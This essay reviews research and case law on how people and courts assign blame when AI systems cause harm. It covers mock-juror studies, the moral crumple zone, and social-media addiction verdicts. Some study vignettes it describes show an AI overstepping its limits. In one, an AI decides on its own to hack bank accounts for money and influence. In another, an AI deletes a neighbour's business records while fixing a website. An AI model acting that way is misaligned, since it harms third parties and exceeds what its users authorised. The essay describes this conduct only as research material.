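When an act seems completely unintentional, going from no harm to extreme harm adds 0.35 to the judged wrongness of a machine's act but only 0.18 to a human's. When the act seems fully intentional, the same change adds 0.65 for a machine and 0.70 for a human. For an extremely harmful act, going from no perceived intent to full perceived intent adds 0.14 for a machine and 0.35 for a human.

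People judge machines mainly by the harm they do, and humans by the combination of harm and intent. Intent also affects how people judge machines, so Hidalgo and colleagues' summary that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes slightly oversimplifies the difference.

This explains why a perceived lack of mind can hurt a machine's reputation as well as protect it. The human driver has a good excuse, since he didn't mean to hit anyone. The same excuse does little for a self-driving car, because people care less about its intentions. Participants even thought the car's action was slightly more intentional than the driver's. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see an accident as bad luck when a human is involved and as an error when a machine is. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the public also expects self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers,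 which would make a crash more disappointing.

The formulas treat harm and intent as causes of perceived wrongness, but the same people rated all three, and replacing a human with a machine changed all three ratings. Someone who already thinks the car did wrong may rate the injury as more harmful for that reason. Hidalgo and colleagues call their causal assumption "heroic", meaning that they consider it untrue, and offer the result as a rule of thumb.

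It also has exceptions. In two stories about people killed by mistake, one involving a suspected terrorist and the other an ambush, people rated both harm and wrongness as high and still judged machines more harshly. People may therefore judge machines more harshly for physical injury for reasons unrelated to intent. The stories don't show whether this is so, because most of those about injury were accidents, while those about unfairness usually looked more deliberate.

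Moral dilemmas give less consistent results. In an earlier experiment, people blamed a human for diverting a runaway mine train so that it killed one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for failing to divert it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated this with 200 people, they found only a slight, nonsignificant difference. PsyPost describes a more recent experiment in which people rated human and AI decisions as equally wrong but blamed the AI more in a dilemma of this kind. In a version called the footbridge dilemma, they blamed the two equally.

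### Giving the machine a mind

If people judge machines by outcomes because they see little mind in them, they should judge a machine more like a person when it seems to have more of a mind. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, 2026) found in 36 studies that humanlike behaviour and cultural context, among other factors, can lead people to see machines as moral agents. Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects judgments of wrongdoing.

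In one study, 625 people in the UK judged the conduct of a character called Alice in the same nine stories, including ones about a falling tree, a tsunami and biased university admissions. Some were told that Alice was a human. The rest were told that she was a machine, with descriptions that varied in whether she could plan and act for herself and whether she could feel.

Describing the machine as able to plan brought judgments of it closer to those of the human. The average distance between the two sets of judgments fell from 0.068 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' formulas to show how wrong people would consider an extremely harmful act.

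| Who Alice is | No intent | Full intent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that can't plan | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Machine that can plan | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Human | 0.37 | 0.96 |

Thinking that a machine can plan makes people judge it more harshly if it seems to have meant the harm, and more leniently if it doesn't. This goes against the simple prediction that people condemn a machine more when they see more of a mind in it. The figures for full intent are less certain than the others because participants rarely saw that much intent in the stories (the median intent rating was 0.2).

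According to the formulas, the ability to plan makes no difference when perceived intent is about 0.53. People in Bigman and colleagues' Study 2 rated the hiring algorithm's intent at 54 out of 100, which may help explain why a humanlike description did not change outrage in their Study 7. The match could be a coincidence, since the two teams used different questions, and a humanlike description may itself make an act seem more intentional.

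Describing the machine as able to feel had no consistent effect on how people judged it. That counts against Hu and colleagues' view that experience, the ability to feel, matters for wrongdoers too. But they report that lower perceived experience and agency explained weaker reactions to AI in their own research. They also cite an experiment in which people were more inclined to condemn and punish an AI system that seemed able to feel. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether particular feelings, such as guilt or remorse, would change people's judgments.

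### When to expect leniency

People tend to be more lenient toward a machine when the same act would suggest a bad motive in a human. Discrimination is the clearest example. In studies reviewed by Hu and colleagues, people were less willing to sign petitions against discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. They were also less angry when an AI system, rather than a human, betrayed them in trust games played for money. The leniency shrinks or disappears when people learn that prejudiced programmers built the system, or when they are asked whether a public body should be held accountable for what happened.

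People tend to judge a machine more harshly than a human when the human could plead bad luck, especially if someone was physically hurt, but this rule is less reliable. The same review cites a study in which people were less dissatisfied with a robot pharmacist that made a prescription error than with a human pharmacist who made one. However, another review, *How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, concludes that people generally blame AI systems more than humans for causing harm. The two reviews may disagree partly because they draw on different mixtures of bias cases and accidents, but the pharmacist study shows that this can't be the whole explanation.

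The video feed that keeps a student awake fits neither pattern well. Nobody suspects the feed of hating him, so knowing it is a machine doesn't make it seem any less malicious. People who judge it by its results could be quite harsh, but only if they notice the harm and connect it to the feed. Participants in these experiments read a short account of what had gone wrong and who or what had done it, while the student's sister would have to work that out for herself.

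## Where does the blame go when a machine cannot carry it?

People who feel less outrage because an algorithm caused the harm may still want someone to answer for it. If they think of the system as a tool, they could blame the company that made it, the person who used it or even the victim, or they could blame nobody. To find out whom people blame, researchers describe a harm involving several parties and ask how much blame each deserves.

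### Henry Brown asks for money

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of bank accounts, causing millions of dollars in losses. In the first of their five studies, a user called Henry Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and it decides on its own to hack the accounts. The 50 participants rated the two parties on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45.

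The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

In the last version, Brown mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign but asks for nothing. The AI infers that money would give it more influence in society and hacks the bank. Participants still gave Brown 49 points, which is high for someone who only mentioned his plans. Some may have felt that a person must be at fault, or the question may have led them to assume that he deserved some blame.

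When the AI chooses the means, it has more independence than in the first version, but Brown is also no longer planning a crime. His innocence could explain why people blamed him less, but it doesn't so easily explain why they blamed the AI more, since the AI hacks the bank in both versions. More independence didn't always bring more blame, though, because the AI's score didn't rise again when it chose its own goal. People may care less about who set the goal than about who decided to break the law.

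Research on robots also suggests that people blame a robot more when it acts independently. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an earlier experiment in which people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously than to one that didn't, even when its autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

In their third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and Brown hacked the bank. Combining the second and third studies gives the blame for a human and an AI in the same role:

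| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

The human got at least 20 more points of blame than the AI in every role. The gap was widest, at 40 points, for following orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an order more easily than an AI can. The obedient AI still got 47 points. Nobody rated an ordinary tool, such as the laptop a human hacker might use, so it is hard to know whether people really held the AI partly to blame or just used the scale loosely.

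### Adding a developer

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In one version, Brown orders the hacking. The developer found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other version, Brown asks only for money and goes grocery shopping while the AI works. The developer skipped security tests that could have revealed the problem.

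The developer got 78 points of blame when the AI followed orders and 82 when it chose the crime, a difference that could be due to chance. Brown's blame fell much more, from 88 to 36.

When the AI chose the crime and the story didn't mention a developer, Brown got 50 points of blame. Adding a developer who was also at fault lowered his blame to 36, even though Brown was more careless in the new story, where the developer expected users to supervise the AI. The AI's blame fell only from 74 to 68, which was not a significant change.

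People went on holding humans responsible when the AI acted independently, which Carro and Lagnado say runs counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. But the philosophers who worry about such gaps ask whether anyone deserves the blame, and in these stories the developer plainly does, having ignored a warning or skipped standard tests. A better test would describe a developer who took every reasonable precaution.

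In the fifth study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, the language model got 70 points, the tool got 79 and Brown got 28. Brown had got 50 points when the AI was a single system, although he had done the same thing. Carro and Lagnado think people spread responsibility over the extra parts. If this also happens with companies, which the study didn't test, a company could reduce its share of the blame by describing its product as a chain of components. Splitting the AI did not lower Brown's score when he had ordered the crime, and he got 93 points.

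### Fifteen points of fault

An American jury can't assign legal fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people assign blame when they learn this. They asked 199 Americans with university degrees to act as jurors, each judging two of four stories in which someone lost $100,000. In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and the system deletes a neighbour's business records from a server they share.

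The jurors first learned a simplified test for legal fault. A party is at fault if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. The jurors then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system, and the company that had developed the system and put it into service (the deployer).

About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. They did so more often when the deployer had helped cause the harm (37% to 40% of judgments) than when it had not (10% to 16%). One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted records and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since it was not directly involved in the deletion. Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

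The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. The new division matters to the victim because victims usually get less money if the jury finds them partly at fault.

Three jurors show the main possibilities. They had all given the same answer in a story about an author who emails his unpublished novel to a few friends. One of them, an editor, uploads it to an AI system to get feedback. The system learns from the file and reveals long excerpts to strangers, and the author loses his book deal. The jurors first assigned 15% of the fault to the AI, and then divided the fault again in different ways:

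| | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues use this allocation as one standard and call any departure from it "blame leakage", which they measure by adding the victim's gain in blame to the user's. The second juror's leakage is 2 + 6 = 8 points, and the third's is 15 + 10 = 25. The third juror moved more than the AI's original 15 points because the deployer's share also fell, by 10 points.

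The second juror's answer has a simpler explanation than a wish to protect the deployer. With the AI gone, the remaining shares add up to only 85%, so dividing each by 0.85 brings the total back to 100%:

author: 10 / 0.85 ≈ 11.8%

deployer: 40 / 0.85 ≈ 47.1%

editor: 35 / 0.85 ≈ 41.2%

This standard allows for proportional rescaling, so the second juror's leakage is zero apart from rounding. The third juror's leakage is still about 17 points, 13 of which went to the author.

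Nguyen and colleagues applied both standards to every judgment that had faulted the AI, ignoring very small shifts. By the first standard, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). It went to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. After proportional rescaling, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%).

The right figure depends on what the deployer owes. American courts often use proportional rescaling when a defendant can't pay, which makes sense if the missing party has no special connection with any of the others. But the AI system does have a special connection with the deployer, which built it and put it into service. If the deployer should answer for the system as an employer answers for an employee, even the second juror has charged the author and the editor for something the deployer should pay for. One juror in another story argued that "if a machine cannot be held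 accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

The 27% figure is the better evidence that some people actively turn against the user or the victim. It may still be too high, because some jurors may have changed their minds about the case for other reasons. The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without being told that the AI could bear none of it, to show how many did.

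If a court subtracts a victim's share of fault from the $100,000, the author can recover at most $75,000 under the third juror's answer, compared with $90,000 under the first juror's.

In a final round, Nguyen and colleagues showed the jurors how their percentages would translate into money. Some jurors learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. They changed their answers enough to cross the cut-off in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't learned such a rule. One juror lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to get compensation, while giving the same reasons as before.

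Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect everything they are owed from any one careless deployer or user. This would help when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

### Does seeing a mind in the machine matter?

Nguyen and colleagues found little sign that people blame a machine because they think it has aims of its own. If they did, the jurors who faulted the AI most should also have seen the most agency in AI. At the end of the study, jurors rated how well the AI systems they use in their own lives can plan, work toward goals and control themselves. The correlation between these ratings and the fault they had assigned to the AI was only 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25). The correlation between fault and how much pleasure and pain they thought such systems could feel was 0.11.

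The interval rules out even a moderate correlation with these ratings, which counts against the idea that beliefs about AI agency explain who blames the machine. But the ratings were about systems such as ChatGPT, not the ones in the stories, and someone can think that ChatGPT has little self-control and still believe that another program acted independently. The agency score also combined only two questions, whose answers did not agree very closely. And the definition of fault didn't mention a mind, so jurors could decide that the AI had failed to take reasonable care in deleting the records without supposing that it wanted anything.

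Experiments that change how people see a particular AI system do find an effect on blame. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, first asked 180 people about wrongs based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of Black people "gorillas". They divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company. Each extra point of mind they perceived in the AI, on a seven-point scale, went with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

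In two further studies, Joo gave the AI a personality. One version of an AI that sets COVID-19 vaccination priorities is called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. An AI that shows violent videos to a three-year-old is called Tony and plays the guitar. These details made people see more of a mind in the AI and blame it more, though still much less than they blamed the programmer or the company.

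Whether the company benefited depended on how Joo asked the question. When 101 people divided 100% of the responsibility for the violent videos, the company got 23% if the AI was Tony and 29% if it had no personality. When another 163 people rated each party's fault separately, the company did not benefit. They rated its fault 6.0 out of 7 with a humanlike AI and 5.6 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The result for Tony is also fragile, because Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. The more usual two-tailed tests would not have found a significant change for either the AI or the company.

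When blame must add up to a fixed total, people can give more to one party only by giving less to another. Juries that divide fault by percentages face the same constraint, though they can't assign any fault to the AI. In ordinary conversation, people can blame Tony without blaming the company any less.

### The artist and the technologist

In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500. It told the public that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, the French art collective that had selected, printed and sold the image. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose code the collective seems to have reused with small changes, got nothing.

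*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used this case to test how descriptions of AI affect credit and blame. Some participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, while others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law.

Participants held the AI less responsible when it was described as a tool than when it was described as an agent. They also gave more responsibility to the artist who had used it and less to the technologist who had created its learning algorithm. They divided a prize or fine of about $400,000 among the humans in a similar way. The artist got the most responsibility under both descriptions.

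Margaryan worries that talk of machine agency hides the power of the people who design and control the machines. In this experiment, such talk led participants to hold the designer more responsible, perhaps because an AI that does more by itself makes its inventor look more important. Joo's results for companies partly support Margaryan's worry, but Joo did not let participants blame a user. If people think an AI is mindless and have no user to blame, the company or its programmers are the obvious choice.

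Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two descriptions differed in what the AI did as well as in wording, because the AI artist did more by itself. An experiment that called the same behaviour "agentic" in one version and "tool-like" in the other would better isolate the effect of wording. Art may also be a special case, as people are used to crediting artists for what they do with their tools.

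### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

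The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

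Elish agrees that the operators and pilots made mistakes. She objects that people treated these mistakes as the whole explanation and paid less attention to designers, managers and regulators. She doesn't think this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months working out the cause by the time the public heard about the accidents.

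Her most recent case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving.

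Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. Experiments on cars give mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they generally blamed automated drivers more. In Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, Brown had gone shopping when he was supposed to be watching the AI, which should have made him a good candidate for a crumple zone, but he got less than half as much blame as the developer. However, participants learned about the developer's failings and Brown's at the same time, whereas in the Uber case the public saw the video of the driver well before the report on the software.

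A moral crumple zone can form even when people see the machine as more than a tool. When Airbus introduced its automated controls, an aviation expert said they would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". People who believe this tend to suspect the pilot first. In the art experiment, participants held the human more responsible because the AI seemed to do less by itself, but pilots and safety drivers can get blamed because the automation seems so good.

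### Makers, users or no one?

None of these studies found that blame disappeared when an AI system seemed to have little agency, but their methods made that result unlikely. Some required participants to assign 100% of the responsibility, and others asked about each party in turn. Someone reading a short news report about an algorithm doesn't have to answer such questions and may not think of blaming anyone.

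When people do assign blame, denying that AI has agency seems to shift it mainly to users, if the story has a user who gave an order or made a choice. Makers share the blame when people know the makers were careless, and may get most of it when there is no user. None of the experiments directly changed people's general view of whether AI is a tool, so this conclusion rests on people's reactions to particular systems.

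It is unclear who counts as the user of the video feed. The student uses it to watch videos, and the company uses it to hold his attention and sell advertisements. When the company says that the app is only a tool and that he chose what to watch, it treats him as the user. He is also the victim, so any blame that shifts from the app to the user or the victim falls on him. His sister could agree that the feed is a tool but reply that the company is the one using it.

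## How does the law treat harm that nobody intended?

Suppose the student sues the company behind the video app because months of lost sleep have damaged his health. He can't sue the feed, so he has to prove his case against the company. The kind of claim he brings determines how much he must prove about anyone's state of mind.

### Degrees of fault

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes, ranks states of mind from purpose down to negligence. Courts use similar categories when one person sues another for compensation. They also recognise strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

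| Degree of fault | What the student must prove about a mind | What it would mean for the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone wanted the harm | Managers wanted him to lose sleep |
| Knowledge | Someone was practically certain of the harm | Managers had data that left no real doubt |
| Recklessness | Someone noticed a serious, unjustified risk and ignored it | A manager read that autoplay might be keeping people up and left it on |
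| Negligence | Nothing, if a reasonable person would have noticed the risk and acted | Nobody checked late-night viewing, but a careful company would have |
| Strict liability | Nothing | The app was defective, however careful the company was |

In suits for compensation, knowledge can count as intent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites *Garratt v. Dailey*, a 1955 case about a five-year-old boy who moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it. He was liable if he was substantially certain that she would try to sit there, even if he didn't want to hurt her.

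A company with millions of users can be practically certain that its app will keep some of them awake. But the American Law Institute's more recent summary of injury law limits this rule to harm to a particular victim or a small group. Otherwise, anyone who built a skyscraper would count as injuring workers intentionally, because some accidents are almost inevitable. The student would therefore do better to argue that the company was reckless or negligent.

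Knowledge may also be spread across a company. One engineer might know that autoplay raises viewing after midnight, while a researcher in another department knows that users complain of exhaustion. Gervais and Nay note that courts in criminal cases have sometimes combined what several employees knew, so a company can be treated as knowing something that no single employee knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this when a case requires proof of intent.

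For negligence, there is a simple formula. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of a harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose that switching off autoplay at midnight would cost $5 per user in lost advertising and enjoyment, and would spare 2% of users a $1,000 loss. The expected loss is $20 per user, which is more than the precaution costs, so a company that leaves autoplay on is negligent. If the precaution would cost $30, leaving autoplay on is reasonable and the injured users get nothing. Under pure strict liability, the company would owe them compensation in both cases, averaging $20 per user. In practice, American courts often decide whether a product's design is defective by weighing its risks against its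 benefits, which brings strict liability closer to negligence.

Negligence requires a foreseeable harm, and a company could argue, as Matthias did about the learning lift, that nobody could have predicted what its software would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law and autonomous AI, expects developers to say this whenever the exact chain of events was new or obscure, and objects that this argument puts responsibility in the wrong place. Courts generally ask whether a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm, even if its details were surprising. The company could not have known which video would keep the student up, but lost sleep is an obvious risk of maximising watch time.

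### Risky agents without intentions

Some legal rules do depend on intent, and a company might escape them by using software instead of people. In US copyright law, wilful infringers can owe up to $150,000 per work. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a language model invents a crime and attributes it to a senator, nobody at the company knew about the statement, and it is hard to say the model knew it was false.

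In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a way to close this loophole. They agree that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense and are technologies that people use, but conclude that those people should be responsible for the risks. Their basic principle is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI agent.

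They would do this in two ways, both of which courts already use for people and companies. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is to ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, trained and ran the program took reasonable care. A company using AI would be liable for carelessness even where a human would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose. Where a human already faces a stricter standard, such as a financial adviser's duty to put clients first, the company would face the same one.

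Under the first approach, a court would presume that the feed intended the student to lose sleep, even though the feed doesn't measure or predict sleep. Under the second, the student would have to show that the company designed or ran the feed carelessly.

Ayres and Balkin argue that companies using AI should face stricter rules than people do. They say the law protects human speakers with tests such as actual malice because people who fear a lawsuit may stay silent, whereas AI programs have no liberty to lose and no fear of being sued. But the programs' makers do fear lawsuits. A company that was liable for every careless falsehood might have its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all, which would be a loss to readers. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interest in hearing a malicious lie doesn't protect the person who tells it. An honest mistake about a public figure is a harder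 case, because the existing rule protects such mistakes partly so that the public can hear a vigorous debate.

Victims can lose even under an objective standard. ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist did not believe it, but Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against him. She found no evidence of actual malice, and she also found that he had not shown negligence, given the company's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users.

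Gervais and Nay also criticise Ayres and Balkin. They call the view that AI systems can't have intentions "metaphysical denial" and argue that intent in law has never depended only on what goes on in a mind. A man who signs a contract as a joke is bound by it if the other party reasonably took him seriously, and companies can commit crimes even though they have no minds. They conclude that courts should ask whether treating a system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular rule.

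Gervais and Nay argue that AI systems can behave in ways that courts associate with intent. They had an AI agent build a web server while they sabotaged the work with missing files, blocked permissions and other faults. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely repeated a failed command and usually tried something else. Such persistence is evidence of purpose in a human defendant.

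But the experiment shows persistence toward an assigned goal, while the difficult legal cases usually involve side effects. The feed's persistence is good evidence that it aims at watch time but gives no reason to think it aims to exhaust viewers. The two proposals are also more alike than the criticism implies. Ayres and Balkin would attribute intentions to AI programs where necessary, and Gervais and Nay would hold people and companies responsible for what the programs do. The proposals differ mainly over whether courts should presume intent in general or decide separately for each kind of rule.

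Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, doubt that rules for human agents are the best way to manage software. Incentives and penalties work on people, but engineers can directly limit what a program can do, for example through the interfaces that connect it to shops and banks. Such limits work better for a program that books holidays than for a feed, whose ordinary, authorised output keeps the student awake. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train AI agents in the duty of loyalty that human agents owe the people they act for. A feed that owed its viewers this duty would need a different goal from its current one.

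### Agnostic algorithms

The US Supreme Court considered recommendation algorithms in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies' algorithms had recommended the Islamic State's videos to people likely to be interested in them.

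The court unanimously ruled for the companies. It described the algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content", because they matched any content with any user who was likely to view it. It said that once the algorithms were running, the companies had at most stood back and watched. Aiding a crime requires conscious, culpable participation, and the court thought that running a platform open to everyone was too much like running a telephone network to meet that test.

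This ruling was about helping someone else commit a crime, so it doesn't imply that a company can ignore injuries that its own product causes. "Agnostic" also describes the indifference that, on Klenk's definition, makes a feed manipulative. If an algorithm recommends videos without regard to whether they recruit terrorists or teach cooking, that is poor evidence that its owner supports terrorism, but building it may still be careless.

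People who sue over recommendations face another obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after trying a "blackout challenge" she had seen in a video that TikTok's algorithm put on her For You page. A federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. The court suggested that the result might have been different if she had searched for the video.

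The judges drew on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from a few weeks earlier. The platforms in that case had argued that choosing and arranging posts is expression that the First Amendment protects. The appeals court reasoned that if a feed is the company's speech when the state tries to regulate it, it is also the company's speech in a case over a child's death.

However, *Moody* left open whether that reasoning applies to feeds that, like the student's, respond only to users' behaviour and have no standards of their own. If ranking by predicted watch time expresses no view, the company may have no speech to protect, but the student may also be unable to use the argument that worked in *Anderson*. Other courts have rejected that argument. In 2025, a different federal appeals court held in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise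 the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

The absence of an intention can also weaken a company's legal defense. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son became absorbed in talking to one and killed himself. The company argued the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage, and asked why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case.

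### The addictive-design trials

In Los Angeles, lawyers for a young woman known as Kaley built their case on this distinction between design and content. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and she said compulsive use had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), her lawyers compared the apps to a "digital casino" and blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. The companies pointed to abuse at home and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause.

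On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Good Morning America reported that jurors answered yes, by ten votes to two, to every question about negligence and failure to warn. They didn't have to find that anyone meant to hurt Kaley. For the failure to warn, it was enough that the companies knew or should reasonably have known of the danger to minors, and that a reasonable platform operator would have warned about it. Social media had to be a substantial factor in her problems, but it didn't have to be the only cause.

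The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and then another $3 million in punitive damages. Only the punitive damages required it to consider the companies' state of mind. California allows such damages for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. Internal documents mattered most on this question. One Meta document said that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", and another noted how often 11-year-olds returned to Instagram, which was supposed to exclude anyone under 13. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It could not assign any to an algorithm, and neither could the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment after they learned the law.

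In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding that Meta's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed within days.

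The appeals will test whether a platform's design can be separated from its content. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman objects that plaintiffs will now always complain about design, which leaves nothing of Section 230. He has a point, because infinite scroll keeps people on a platform only if there is content to scroll through. But Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader, says in the same article that infinite scroll and autoplay were designed to increase the time people spend on the platform. A company can change both features without removing any posts.

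The student could use Kaley's argument about autoplay, since autoplay keeps him watching whatever comes next. His complaint that the feed fills his nights with angry videos is harder to separate from the content of those videos. He might have to rely on *Anderson* for that complaint, and a court in the region that includes Charleston would probably reject that argument.

He would have one advantage over social media researchers, because a jury has to decide only what happened to him, not what happens on average. But a jury has no comparison group, so Kaley's jurors couldn't see how she would have fared without Instagram. The verdict in her case is weak evidence about social media users in general.

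Courts have since had few chances to clarify the law because the companies have mostly settled. Meta settled with the states in August 2026. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that the deal involved 47 states, and Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) later valued it at up to $18 billion. The first school district chosen for trial also settled. A second Los Angeles case, brought by two teenagers, had reached jury selection when Meta settled with the second teenager. Snap's settlement on 2 November ended the case without a verdict.

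New Mexico's lawsuits used a different legal theory. The day before Kaley's verdict, a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. A company can avoid that kind of liability by being honest about a dangerous product, but honesty would not protect it from a claim that the design was negligent. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a case about privacy and hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal.

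### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law considers both intent and effects. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex, and a worker who alleges it has to prove a discriminatory motive. The act also forbids disparate impact, which means using a practice that disadvantages a protected group without a good enough business reason, even if the employer had no discriminatory motive.

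The Supreme Court recognised the second kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. Far fewer Black workers than white workers qualified, and the company could not show that the requirements predicted who would do the work well. The court held that Congress had directed the act "to the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

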